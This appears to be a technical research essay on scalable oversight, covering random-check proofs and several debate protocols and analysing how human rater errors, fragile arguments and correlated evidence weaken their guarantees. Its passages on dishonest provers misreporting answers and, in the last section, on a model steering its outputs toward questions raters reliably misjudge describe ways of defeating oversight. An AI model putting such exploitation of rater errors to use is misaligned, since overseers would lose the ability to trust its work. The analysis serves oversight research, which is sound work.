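If α + β is at most ε, M gives the same result on the prover's list as on the right answers. The prover has already proved what M outputs on that list, so the result the verifier accepts is right.

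Human errors therefore use up part of the tolerance, and the random checks must keep misreports within the rest. With a tolerance of 5% and a 1% risk of missing too many misreports, the number of checks needed rises with the human error rate as follows.

| Human errors (α) | Misreports M can still tolerate (β) | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 90 |
| 2% | 3% | 152 |
| 4% | 1% | 459 |
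| 4.9% | 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 5% | None | Every answer |

If the human error rate exceeds 5%, even checking every answer gives no guarantee. The checks only compare the prover's answers with the rater's, so a prover that repeats the rater's mistakes passes them all.

The shares α and β are added because ε measures M's tolerance for changes to the right answers. Chen and colleagues instead measure tolerance for changes to the actual oracle's answers, which here are the rater's. If M tolerates a share ε of changes to the rater's answers, it is enough for α and β each to be at most ε, because the right answers and the prover's answers are then both close enough to the rater's for M to give the same result on all three lists.

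For a majority vote, overseers could estimate this second kind of tolerance by asking raters a random sample of M's questions. If raters answer "yes" to about 70%, the majority is right as long as raters are wrong on fewer than about 20% of the questions. The sample can't show how often raters are wrong, so overseers would need other evidence for that.

The protocol also penalises a model for giving right answers where the raters are wrong. If the raters are wrong about 5% of the questions, a model that lists the right answer to every question has a 1% chance of passing 90 checks. To pass reliably, it has to predict the raters' mistakes and repeat them.

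Even a model that faithfully predicts the raters' answers will get some wrong. If it gets 1% wrong, it will match the raters on all 90 checks only 40% of the time. The verifier could allow for this by making 200 checks and accepting up to five mismatches. The faithful model would then pass 98% of the time, while a model that misreported 5% of the answers would pass about 6% of the time.

The random choice of checks limits misreports because the prover must settle on its list before the checks are chosen, but it doesn't limit human errors. The share α is the raters' error rate on the questions M asks about this input, and the model may have shaped those questions. In the earlier example, raters misjudged 5% of clauses in ordinary contracts but 30% in the drafts of a model that had learned to use double exceptions. A task that tolerates 10% wrong answers would be safe for the ordinary contracts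 but not for the drafts.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) separates two assumptions. One is that the computation is stable under small changes. The other, "good human input", is that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge.

### When a misreport changes the next question

The bound α + β ≤ ε also holds for adaptive questions, but α is harder to limit. An answer on the prover's list can be wrong only if the prover misreported the rater or the rater was wrong, so the share of wrong answers is still at most α + β. However, misreports can change which questions M asks next, and α has to be the raters' error rate on the questions M actually asks.

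Suppose M first chooses between two research fields and then asks about 999 studies. Raters misjudge 1% of studies in the first field, which is the relevant one, and 30% in the second. M has a tolerance of 10%, so it would reach the right verdict in either field if nearly all the answers were right. In an honest run, α is about 1%, so the result is safe.

A dishonest prover misreports only the first of 1,000 answers, so β is 0.1%. M's questions are now about the second field, and α rises to about 30%. The prover can report all the remaining answers truthfully and rely on the raters' own mistakes to make the result wrong. If the verifier checks 90 answers at random, it has only a 9% chance of catching the misreport.

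Overseers therefore need a limit on α for every run that a prover could cause with a few misreports, not just a low error rate on the questions in an honest run. If only a few answers in M determine which questions come later, overseers could have raters check all of those answers and a random sample of the rest.

### Can repetition make a task robust?

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many natural tasks robust to some wrong answers. For example, overseers could rephrase each question, or ask several people and take the majority answer. The paper lists a formal version of this idea as an open problem.

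Simple repetition fails for the contract check, at least by their definition, because an adversary can concentrate the errors on one clause. With one rater for each of the 400 clauses, a single wrong answer can change the verdict. With three raters per clause, it takes two wrong answers out of 1,200, and with 101, it takes 51 out of 40,400. The number of errors that M survives rises from 0 to 50, but as a share of all answers, it never exceeds 1/800, or 0.125%.

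At that tolerance, the verifier would need about 3,700 random checks to have only a 1% risk of missing too many misreports. Asking one rater to read each of the 400 clauses would take less work.

Repetition does help against errors scattered at random, but not against a misunderstanding that raters share.

Error-correcting codes tolerate a large share of errors by spreading each piece of information over many answers. For the contract, an overseer could pick random sets of clauses and ask whether each set contains an odd number of bad ones. The answer is a linear function of the set, so the two-query corrector could recover the verdict on any single clause even if nearly a quarter of the answers were wrong. But a typical set contains 200 clauses, and a rater would have to judge all of them to answer one question. If the rater had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each clause, the answer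 would be right barely more than half the time.

Tasks that are robust from the start usually combine many small pieces of evidence, as when M checks whether most studies agree. Overseers can settle the simplest of these by random sampling, without a prover. Single-prover proofs would be most useful for robust tasks that are too complicated to settle by sampling. Chen and colleagues don't determine which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough, and leave that to future experiments.

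## Debate when the judge is noisy or the argument fragile

Debate adds a second model, the *critic*, which can point out the prover's errors. Every version of debate still ends with a human judgment, but the versions differ in what they assume about that judgment.

### Raters who answer differently each time

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) covers a judge whose answers are independent random draws. In their review of the caffeine literature, one step of M (the full procedure, which is impractical to run) is to judge whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. If three quarters of raters would say yes, the correct record of this step is a 3/4 probability of yes.

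Small errors in such probabilities can add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires M to be *K-Lipschitz*. For the real oracle O and any other oracle O′,

|Pr[M accepts with O] − Pr[M accepts with O′]| ≤ K × D,

where D is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of a "yes" on any question. If M picks one of 1,000 studies at random and reports a rater's verdict on it, K is 1. If M computes an exclusive or of 1,000 answers, K is about 1,000. An error probability of only 0.1% on each answer then makes the result wrong 43% of the time.

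The debate goes through M step by step.

1. The prover states the probability that the next answer is "yes", for example 3/4.
2. The prover and the critic each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and keep only the part after the decimal point.
3. If the result is at most 3/4, the prover records "yes". Otherwise it records "no", and M continues from there.
4. The critic may stop the debate at any step and dispute the stated probability. The verifier then puts that one question to many randomly chosen raters, and the prover wins if the share of yeses is close enough to 3/4.
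5. If the critic never stops the debate, M's recorded result stands.

Each model chooses its number without seeing the other's. If either number is uniformly random, the result of step 2 is too, so a dishonest model can't steer the recorded answers. The linear self-corrector disguises x as x + r for the same reason.

The number of rater answers grows as K² and doesn't depend on how many steps M has. But "close enough" means within 1/(600K), and with the constants in the proof, a challenge takes about 20 million rater answers when K is 1. A tighter analysis would lower that figure, but measuring a share of about 75% to within half the tolerance would still take more than a million. The scheme saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

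In return, an honest prover wins at least 60% of debates and a dishonest one at most 40%, provided that M, run in full with the same noisy raters, would be right more than two thirds of the time. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of error to 1%.

The theorem therefore handles fresh noise. It also handles private errors if the verifier chooses a new rater for each answer, because differences between people then act as noise. It doesn't handle a judge who is consistently wrong about a question. Suppose nine in ten raters miss the incorrect adjustment for sleep in the caffeine trial. The probability that a rater finds a flaw is then 10%, so a prover that states 90% because the flaw is real loses, while one that states 10% survives every challenge.

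The K-Lipschitz condition can't fix this. It limits the effect of small changes in probability, even if they affect every question. But the raters' shared mistake changes the probability on one question by 90 percentage points, so if K is 2 or more, the formula allows M's result to change completely. Robust computations, by contrast, tolerate completely wrong answers as long as there are few of them.

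### Arguments that depend on every step

In this protocol, the prover has to write out all of M's steps. A *recursive* debate avoids that. The prover splits its claim into a few sub-claims, the critic picks one, the prover splits that one, and so on until a person can judge what is left. But the critic may know that an argument contains a flaw without knowing where it is.

A debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it had come up in debates between people. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest prover claims that x is prime. The prover divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains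 a factor. Both models can use a quick test to show that x isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. The critic can only guess which range to attack, and after several rounds it will almost certainly have picked a range that doesn't contain the factor.

*Prover-estimator debate* has the critic, now called the estimator, give a probability for each sub-claim. The prover then has to say which estimate is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a probability of 90%. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't reliably gain reward by challenging any of these estimates. A prover that finds an error earns a reward in proportion to the error's size, and the last round compares the estimate with a human answer.

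This protects against false arguments, but an honest prover also needs a way to defeat a dishonest estimator. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, all of them correct. The estimator claims that the conclusion is certainly false because exactly one step is wrong, and that the wrong step is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. It can then consistently give each step a 99.9% probability of being correct. Whichever step the prover picks, the human judge confirms it, and the estimator is off by only 0.1 percentage points. That error is too small to punish, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion.

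The theorem therefore requires *stability*. Take the right answers to the sub-claims and let a random disturbance reverse each of them with probability at most p. The split is ρ-stable if no such disturbance, for any p, reverses the conclusion with probability greater than ρp. When every step has to be right, ρ equals the number of steps, because a disturbance can reverse one step chosen at random and always change the conclusion. When a conclusion rests on many studies that mostly agree, ρ may be as low as 4. (This is the definition in the paper's 2026 revision, which corrected an earlier one.)

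Without stability, the protocol may fail to reward a true claim, but an estimator can still resist false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness rather than safety. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes points out that requiring stability excludes a lot, including any proof in which every step must be correct. For mathematics, the models could write proofs that a computer checks, leaving debate for claims that rest on accumulated evidence.

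A prover can sometimes make a fragile argument stable by giving several independent pieces of evidence for each step and taking a majority vote. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, shows that even a small correlation limits the benefit of adding evidence. If the errors in every two pieces have a correlation of 1%, averaging any number of pieces reduces the variance no more than averaging 100 independent pieces would.

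The guarantee against false claims holds only on average over questions, and the estimator's strategy depends on the particular prover it faces. The strategy's size grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims per split. For ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion. The proof shows that such a strategy exists, but it constructs the strategy using correct answers that nobody has, so in practice training would have to find it.

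*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the only attempt so far to train models from start to finish in prover-estimator debate, and the attempt failed. Guan and Hou trained two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, as prover and estimator to debate questions about long texts, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. This is weak evidence about larger models. The experiment also changed the game's incentives by training the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts rather than compete with the prover for reward.

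### Checking how sensitive a claim is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover splits its claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. If the critic shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks one sub-claim at random for the next round. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining sub-claim.

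Suppose the prover argues that most of 600 papers support a claim about caffeine by saying that 400 of them do. If most of the papers don't support it, then at most 300 do, so the prover must have misreported at least 100 of the 400. The critic can pick one of the 400 at random, without knowing which are misreported, and have at least a 1/4 chance of picking a misreported one.

A prover could hide a lie better by claiming a narrower majority. If it says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false answer is enough to change the conclusion, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The sensitivity objection prevents this, because the rules limit in advance how sensitive a claim may be.

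The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. A *sensitive block* is any set of sub-claims for which reversing the prover's answer to every one would change the conclusion. The critic gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that achieves this. For 400 papers out of 600, every sensitive block includes at least 100 of the 400, so a weight of 1/100 on each of the 400 is enough, and ρ is 4. For 50 papers out of 99, each of the 50 is a sensitive block alone and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

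The critic picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the prover's conclusion is false, the prover's wrong answers form a sensitive block, because reversing all of them gives the right answers and hence the right conclusion. That block has total weight at least 1, so the critic picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. This works for any rule that combines the sub-claims, including rules under which some matter more than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' revised stability condition is equivalent, since a split is ρ-stable exactly when the fractional block sensitivity at the right answers is at most ρ.

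The simpler protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees hold for every individual question, and the critic can use the same strategy against any prover. The critic only has to understand how the argument fits together, which is much easier than finding its flaw. But the limit on sensitivity also applies to honest provers. If the limit is 4 and only 55% of papers support the claim, an honest prover can't defend it by counting papers.

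### The cost of depth

A wrong answer in one round becomes a false claim in the next, where the critic again has at least a 1/ρ chance of following the error. The chance of catching a false claim over d rounds is therefore at least 1/ρᵈ, so catching it reliably takes a number of debates proportional to ρᵈ. If every round is a majority vote over 600 sub-claims, ρ and ρᵈ depend on the claimed majority as follows.

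| Share claimed in support | ρ | ρᵈ for 3 rounds | ρᵈ for 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| Two thirds | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 60% | 6 | 216 | 46,656 |
| 55% | 11 | 1,331 | About 1.8 million |
| 51% | 51 | 132,651 | About 18 billion |

When the claimed support is two thirds, catching a false claim with 99% probability takes 293 debates at a depth of 3 and about 18,900 at a depth of 6. Each debate ends with one human judgment, so at a depth of 3 people make 293 judgments instead of judging all 216 million final sub-claims. But many real majorities are narrower than two thirds, and the number of debates needed then rises very quickly.

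Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better. Suppose every split in an argument of depth d has a sensitivity of at least ρ. For any plan that makes m queries, there is a set of final answers that would change the truth of the top claim if they were all reversed, yet the plan has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of asking about any of them. The checker would therefore usually see no difference. To be right 99% of the time, it needs at least 0.98 × ρᵈ queries, which is 63 at a depth of 3 and 4,015 at a depth of 6 when ρ is 4.

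This lower bound holds even if the critic is honest and the checker can read the entire argument. The count includes the critic's predictions of human answers as well as the questions that go to people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' earlier protocol needs just one human answer, but only because the critic works through every step itself.

The proof also assumes that the final questions are all different and that human judgment is a black box, so the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. Self-correctors are efficient because they use known relations between answers, and a protocol that used such relations between human judgments might beat the bound. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could have full access to something like the code of human judgment, but they leave open whether weaker structure would help.

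### When the final judgment is wrong

In Li and colleagues' theorem, the final human judgment is correct by definition, so an honest prover never loses, and a single loss proves that the prover gave a wrong answer. But if raters are wrong about 1% of the final sub-claims, an honest prover has only a 5% chance of getting through 293 debates without a loss, so a loss no longer proves that the answer was wrong.

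Low sensitivity does offer some protection if the overseers count losses instead. Suppose 400 of 600 papers support the claim, but raters wrongly reject 20 of the 400. In a one-round debate, an honest prover loses 5% of the time. Now suppose only 300 papers support the claim, and a dishonest prover says 400 do. In the worst case, the raters' 20 mistakes all fall on papers the prover misreported, and the critic can still expose 80 of the 400, so the dishonest prover loses 20% of the time. If the overseers run 100 debates and allow up to 11 losses, the honest prover passes more than 99% of the time and the dishonest one about 1%.

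The paper gives no general bound for this case, but one follows from its proof. Let δ be the raters' error rate on the final questions that the critic's random picks lead to. An honest prover loses a debate with probability δ. A prover with a false claim reaches a wrong final answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, and the raters miss it with a probability of at most δ, so it loses with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ − δ. Counting losses is guaranteed to separate the two only if

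δ < 1/(2ρᵈ).

For ρ = 4, the raters' error rate must be below 12.5% with one round, 0.78% with three, and 0.012% with six. Confirming the last figure with 95% confidence would take about 24,500 test questions, all answered correctly. So a low sensitivity protects against the judge's mistakes in a shallow debate, but each further round divides the tolerated error rate by ρ, and overseers need deep debates for long and difficult work.

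The bound also requires the critic to pick at random, as the protocol prescribes. In the original theorem, it doesn't matter if the critic cheats, because every final answer supports an honest prover. But when raters are fallible, a critic that knows of one question, among the 216 million, that they get wrong can choose the path to that question and defeat the honest prover every time. Overseers can prevent this by making the random choices themselves.

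The prover's part is harder to take over, because the prover decides how to split each claim and so influences which questions the raters eventually face. δ therefore has to be low for every split the prover might choose.

People also have to make an earlier judgment. Before each round continues, someone must accept that the split is valid, meaning that the right answers to the sub-claims settle the main claim. Suppose the prover argues that the caffeine trial is sound because it assigned students at random, used a placebo, enrolled enough students and adjusted for sleep. All four statements are true, and requiring all four gives a sensitivity of only 4. A rater who thinks that adjusting for more variables is always safer will wrongly accept this split. The critic then has no false sub-claim to find, no matter how many debates the overseers run. The theorem assumes that people can easily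 recognize valid splits, and random sampling doesn't correct their errors when they can't.

Charlie Steiner raised a similar concern about prover-estimator debate, asking what happens if people always rate negative-sounding claims as improbable. Irving replied that such a bias can make M unsafe before any debate begins, though a protocol might compensate for some systematic errors.

A judge's mistake may be less fixed in practice than the theory assumes, because the debaters' arguments can change the judge's mind. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested this with judges, about half of whom started with a false general belief relevant to the question. Debate helped human judges correct their judgments but didn't help weaker AI models in the same role. This is more encouraging for debates that end with a person than for plans to save money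 by having a cheaper model answer the final question.

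## Letting one debater overrule a share of the judgments

In the debates described so far, the human's final answer stands even when it is wrong. In a 2025 post on systematic human errors, Irving proposes letting one debater overrule the human on a limited share of questions. A claim then counts only if it would still win with those answers overruled. This is the most direct published attempt to make oversight tolerate wrong judgments without knowing which ones are wrong.

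### The rule

Irving starts from a procedure that would be safe if the human never erred, and assumes that real people are wrong on at most a share δ of questions drawn from some distribution μ. The errors can follow any pattern, and nobody has to know where they are. If overseers do know where some are, Irving hopes they can deal with those by other means.

One debater, the *defender*, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and the other, the *attacker*, tries to refute it. The attacker also chooses a *classifier*, which labels every possible question "keep" or "reject".

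1. When the debate reaches a rejected question, the attacker may replace the human's answer with any other answer.
2. The rejected questions may make up at most a share δ of μ.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender wins exactly when some argument survives every rewriting these rules permit. If such an argument exists, the defender presents it and wins whatever the attacker rewrites. If none exists, any argument the defender presents will fail under some permitted rewriting, and the attacker will find that rewriting.

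This protects against human error because the attacker may reject all the judgments people got wrong, so one permitted rewriting corrects every mistake. An argument that survives all permitted rewritings survives that one too, so it would also have convinced a judge who never erred. The attacker doesn't have to be honest for this to work, as long as it tries to win.

### An example with ten judgments

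Suppose μ consists of ten equally weighted questions, each about whether a particular caffeine study is sound. A δ of 10% lets the debater overrule one answer, and a δ of 30% lets the debater overrule three. One argument needs "yes" on any seven questions, and another needs "yes" on all ten.

| Argument needs | Raters' yeses | Attacker may overrule one | Attacker may overrule three |
|---|---|---|---|
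| Any seven | 10 | 9 left, wins | 7 left, wins |
| Any seven | 8 | 7 left, wins | 5 left, loses |
| All ten | 10 | 9 left, loses | 7 left, loses |

Now suppose only six studies are sound, but raters wrongly approve a seventh. The false claim that at least seven are sound would win an ordinary debate. An attacker who may overrule one answer can defeat it by changing any "yes" to "no", without knowing which one is wrong. But if only five studies are sound and raters approve eight, the raters have made three mistakes, more than the budget allows for. Overruling one answer still leaves seven approvals, so the false claim wins.

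The raters' mistakes can also hurt a true claim. If eight studies are sound and the defender needs seven approved, the argument can tolerate one wrong judgment but not two. The defender therefore loses if raters wrongly reject one study and the attacker overrules the approval of another. To be sure of winning, the defender of a true claim needs an argument that tolerates twice as many wrong judgments as the attacker may overrule.

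### True claims that nobody can defend

A self-corrector also tolerates errors wherever they are placed, but it does so by running the program on random inputs, and it returns the right answer even for an input on which the program always fails. Irving's rule doesn't recover right answers. If an argument depends on whether the caffeine trial should have adjusted for sleep, the attacker can overrule the raters on that question, whether or not they are right. The argument then no longer counts, and the overseers have learned nothing about whether the trial should have made the adjustment.

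Losing a debate therefore doesn't show that a claim is false. Overseers can hold a second debate about the opposite claim. As long as people's error rate is at most δ, the two claims can't both win, because the right answers would then have to support both. They can both lose, however. In the example, if the attacker may overrule one answer, neither "at least seven are sound" nor its opposite can win when raters approve six or seven studies, and if the attacker may overrule three, neither can win when raters approve four to nine.

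The contract check does much worse. Let μ consist of the contract's 400 clauses, and let the attacker overrule the raters' judgments on 5% of them, or 20. The attacker can block approval by overruling the raters on one good clause, so no contract can ever pass. The opposite claim, that at least one clause is bad, wins only if the raters find at least 21 bad clauses, since the attacker can overrule 20 of those judgments.

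Many practical arguments contain such a point. UK AISI gives the example of debaters who first spell out what a problem means and then present several pieces of evidence. If they spell it out wrongly, all the evidence may be useless. Progress on two open problems in its research agenda, both about prover-estimator debate, could help. The first is to find theorems for turning fragile arguments into stable ones, as error correction does for computations. The second is whether an argument needs less stability if the aim is only to prevent intentional mistakes. Irving's rule treats every mistake as if an opponent had placed it, but this problem is based on the intuition that accidental mistakes do less damage than strategic ones.

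Overseers could also use what they know about when people err. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on Irving's post, argues that a theory of human error should be much more detailed. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. Some of these causes produce random errors, while others bias judgments in a particular direction.

Separate budgets would be one way to use such knowledge. Suppose half of all questions are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is 3%. With a single budget of 3%, the attacker can use all of it on routine questions and overrule 6% of them. With separate budgets, the attacker can overrule only 0.5% of routine questions, so an argument that rests on routine questions and tolerates 2% errors among them would succeed. But the overseers would then have to justify two error rates instead of one.

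### The halting-oracle objection

Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked which questions have arguments that still work when one debater can overrule a share of the judgments, and offered an analogy that suggests there may be few. In the analogy, the human is replaced by a *halting oracle*, which reports whether a given computer program eventually stops or runs forever. No ordinary program can work this out in every case. The debate is about whether one program, T, stops, and μ gives every program equal weight.

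The attacker can then overrule the oracle on T and every program related to T, because together they are a tiny share of all programs. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 1,000 bits, and a budget of 1% covers about 2⁹⁹³ of them. If the essential part of T takes up 100 bits, fewer than one program in 10²⁷ contains it. Overruling the oracle on all of those uses almost none of the attacker's budget. The defender has little chance of winning unless it can prove the answer without the oracle.

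Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and noted that it assumes the attacker chooses the classifier after seeing the question. Irving's proposed implementation works in that order. In his reply, Irving discussed how to set the budget but didn't address the analogy.

Making the attacker choose earlier would weaken the objection, since a fixed set covering 1% of programs would include a randomly chosen T only 1% of the time. But it would also weaken the protection, because the attacker would have to spread one budget over every claim that might come up. It might win more debates by undermining true claims than by correcting human errors, and false claims that relied on the remaining errors could then win.

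The same problem arises with human judgments. Suppose 400 of 600 studies support a claim about caffeine, and the defender argues that most of them do. The attacker has to overrule 100 answers to remove the majority. If μ consists of just these 600 studies, 100 answers are about 17% of μ, more than a budget of 5% allows. If μ includes a million studies from all of science, 100 answers are only 0.01%, and a budget of 5% allows 50,000. The claim would then be defensible only with a budget below 0.01%, and overseers could hardly confirm that people's error rate is that low.

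### Which claims escape

Narrowing μ to one topic helps the defender, but it requires a stronger assumption about the raters. They may do well on research in general and still share a misconception about caffeine that makes them wrong about a fifth of caffeine studies. Chen and colleagues narrow μ as far as possible by counting errors only among the questions that arise in the computation. Dai's objection then doesn't apply, because unrelated questions can't enlarge the attacker's budget, but the raters have to be accurate enough on that set of questions.

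With a broad μ, a claim can still win if its evidence comes from a large part of μ. A claim about how often published studies report their methods fully might win this way, because almost any study bears on it. A claim that depends on a very common question might also win, because the attacker can't reject a question that by itself makes up more than a share δ of μ. The defender is also safe wherever it can replace human judgment with a computer-checked proof.

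Questions with a random self-reduction also withstand such overruling, because their evidence is spread over all possible questions. The earlier program P, which is meant to multiply by 17 modulo 100, gives 12 wrong answers, including 0 for 36. The defender claims the right answer for 36 is 12. Each of the 100 possible values of r provides one piece of evidence, P(36 + r) − P(r), and each of the program's answers appears in two of these pieces. If the attacker may overrule 12 more answers, at most 24 are wrong, and they spoil at most 48 pieces. At least 52 pieces still give 12, so the defender wins. The defender can use the self-corrector as its argument here, provided the judge accepts that the function is linear.

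In comments on the conditions for prover-estimator debate, Irving points out that any yes-or-no problem can in principle be given this kind of support by extending it to a polynomial. In that debate, the extension would supply "lots of independent evidence" for almost anything. Irving calls the trick silly and rules it out by requiring that the prover know how to answer the resulting questions correctly. If the trick were used with human judgments, people would again have to judge impossible studies.

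### Using a saved copy as the classifier

An attacker can't write down a classifier that covers every possible question, because the list would be far too long. Irving's solution is to use a saved copy of the attacker as the classifier. This adapts *cross-examination*, which relies on saved copies of a debater's state. UK AISI explains that Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination in 2020 to stop debaters from winning through ambiguous language.

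1. The debaters receive the question.
2. The overseers save a copy of the attacker, which Irving calls Cliff.
3. They draw questions at random from μ and ask Cliff whether it would reject each one, restoring the saved state every time. This tests whether Cliff stays within the budget.
4. The debate begins. Whenever it reaches a question for the human, the overseers ask a freshly restored Cliff about that question. If Cliff rejects it, the attacker may set the answer.

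Restoring the state keeps the model from adapting its answers to what came before, as in the rewinding protocol. Guan and colleagues formally describe such a model as a fixed function from the messages it has received to its next reply. If only the question about rejection varies, that function is a classifier.

The sampling in step 3 takes little effort because it requires neither human judgments nor known answers. Suppose the limit is 1% and the overseers allow up to 125 rejections in 10,000 sampled questions. Cliff would then pass more than 99% of the time with a true rejection rate of 1%, and about 2% of the time with a true rate of 1.5%. But the test measures only how often Cliff rejects questions from μ, and the questions that come up in the debate may be very different.

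Both debaters can predict what Cliff will do, because both continue from the point at which the overseers saved it. Suppose one argument needs "yes" on the first five of the ten caffeine studies, another needs "yes" on the last five, and Cliff may reject only one study. The defender can predict which study Cliff will reject and choose the argument that doesn't depend on it. A defender with unlimited resources gains nothing from this prediction, because it could have combined the two into a single argument ("either the first five are sound or the last five are"), which holds whichever study Cliff rejects. In practice, the prediction saves the defender from presenting every alternative.

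### Difficulties that Irving concedes

Cliff has to be ready before the debate starts, which Irving thinks could be very hard. In a long debate, the argument may depend on a detail that neither debater had considered beforehand. Cliff must decide whether to reject a question about that detail without knowing how the debate reached it or what else will come up. Its decisions on all possible questions must also fit within the budget.

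It might be easier to build the classifier gradually as the debate moves into smaller sub-claims, but Irving doesn't know how to do this. The attacker can't simply divide its budget between the branches of an argument, because different branches may ask the human the same question. For example, the attacker might assign half its budget to each of two branches that rely on the caffeine trial. If it rejects the trial in only one branch, the same question gets two answers. If it rejects the trial in both, it isn't clear which branch's budget the rejection should count against.

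The result about surviving arguments also assumes unlimited computing power. A realistic attacker can reject only sets of questions that it can describe efficiently, and human errors may not form such a set. This limit makes some true claims easier to defend, but it could also let a false claim win if the attacker can't identify the errors that the claim relies on. Irving suspects that a meaningful guarantee is still possible, but isn't confident.

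Such a guarantee would probably require the attacker to know whatever the defender knows. In the comments on prover-estimator debate, Irving says the second debater should be similar to the first and have access to its thoughts or context. Otherwise, a stronger defender could find arguments that the attacker can't answer. In Irving's budget protocol, a defender that knew more about people's mistakes could build its case on errors that the attacker had no reason to reject.

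### What has followed

In his post, Irving mentioned upcoming work on debaters with limited computing power and hoped to combine it with the error budget. UK AISI's research agenda now lists a version of that combination as an open problem. The problem is whether prover-estimator debate can let the estimator keep questions that exploit systematic bias from reaching the human.

An estimator that is right where most raters are wrong currently loses to one that predicts their mistake. Letting the accurate estimator block the question would remove this penalty. But the protocol would have to limit blocking, since otherwise a dishonest estimator could block every question it expected to lose.

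*Can we trust the judge*, a forum proposal, suggests having a third AI agent, rather than a debater, flag sub-claims that are likely to exploit human biases. The agent would need a model of where people go wrong. This might help with known biases, but Irving's budget for overruling judgments is meant for errors that nobody has located.

Irving's protocol would be difficult to test with human debaters because, as UK AISI notes, they can't fully replicate saved copies. UK AISI also suggests studying how small disturbances affect oversight protocols when people take part. In one simpler experiment of this kind, researchers could change a few human answers in completed debates and count how many verdicts change.

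The research agenda belongs to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a fund launched in 2025 that awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. Applications are closed, and the fund is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The newer protocols take other approaches. Li and colleagues limit how sensitive an argument may be, but treat the final human judgment as correct. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote a year after the post, still predicts that systematic flaws in human judgment will leave undetected errors in alignment research.

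## Whether a capable model could aim at the errors that remain

Raters who misjudge 5% of questions are fairly reliable as long as those questions make up only 5% of what they see. A model whose work they judge may bring up the same questions far more often. Four conditions together would make this likely:

1. Raters get some questions wrong reliably.
2. The model can learn what kind of output leads to those questions.
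3. The model's output influences which questions the raters see.
4. Training rewards the model for output that leads there.

Some errors occur reliably, since even experts' answer keys repeat textbook mistakes. This matters because training can't easily exploit an error that comes and goes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers that make mistakes. In one experiment it describes, training exploited a checker that wrongly accepted every answer containing a certain word, but not one whose error occurred only half the time.

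Finding the errors may take little extra skill. The single-prover proofs already need a model that can predict raters' verdicts. If that model can also work out the right answers, it can tell where the raters are wrong. A weaker model can find some errors by trial, because each approval of a bad answer makes similar answers more likely.

How much the model influences the questions raters answer depends on the task. A model that writes a contract helps shape every question about it. A model that takes a fixed test doesn't choose the test questions, but it writes the explanations that raters read, and raters also have to judge whether those explanations are sound.

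The condition about rewards is the least certain. A wrong approval brings the same reward as a right one, so a model gains from steering toward errors only if honest work would bring less. A model that can easily write 400 sound clauses gains nothing by including flawed double exceptions. A more capable model can find human errors more easily, but it has less to gain from them on tasks it can do well.

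Training can leave only the errors that raters miss, even if the model has no intention to deceive. Suppose each contract a model drafts contains ten flawed clauses, of which raters catch five. Training on their verdicts gradually removes those five. The contracts then have half as many flaws, but raters overlook all the flaws that remain. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* adds that further training could make the remaining errors even harder to spot.

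### Why a self-corrector doesn't have this problem

Each query the two-query corrector makes is uniformly random, whatever number it starts from. An adversary who placed the errors and chose that number therefore still could not influence which questions the program receives, and a trial's chance of failure is at most 2δ for every error set of size δ.

With human judges, the natural distribution, on which somebody may have measured δ, can differ from the induced distribution that the model's behaviour creates.

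### How far the error rate can rise

Suppose that no question is more than B times as frequent under the induced distribution as under the natural one. The induced error rate is the total frequency of all the questions in the error set. Each of them is at most B times as frequent as before, and their natural frequencies add up to δ. Therefore

induced error rate ≤ Bδ.

In the contract example, the 30% error rate equals this limit because the raters err only on double exceptions, which became six times as common.

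When B reaches 1/δ, the bound is 100%, and every judgment can be wrong. This happens if the model brings up only questions from the error set, each 1/δ times as often as before. That is a 100-fold increase if the natural error rate is 1%, and a 10,000-fold increase if it is 0.01%. A model can make a rare feature that much more common, for example by putting a phrase that appears in one contract in 10,000 into every contract it writes.

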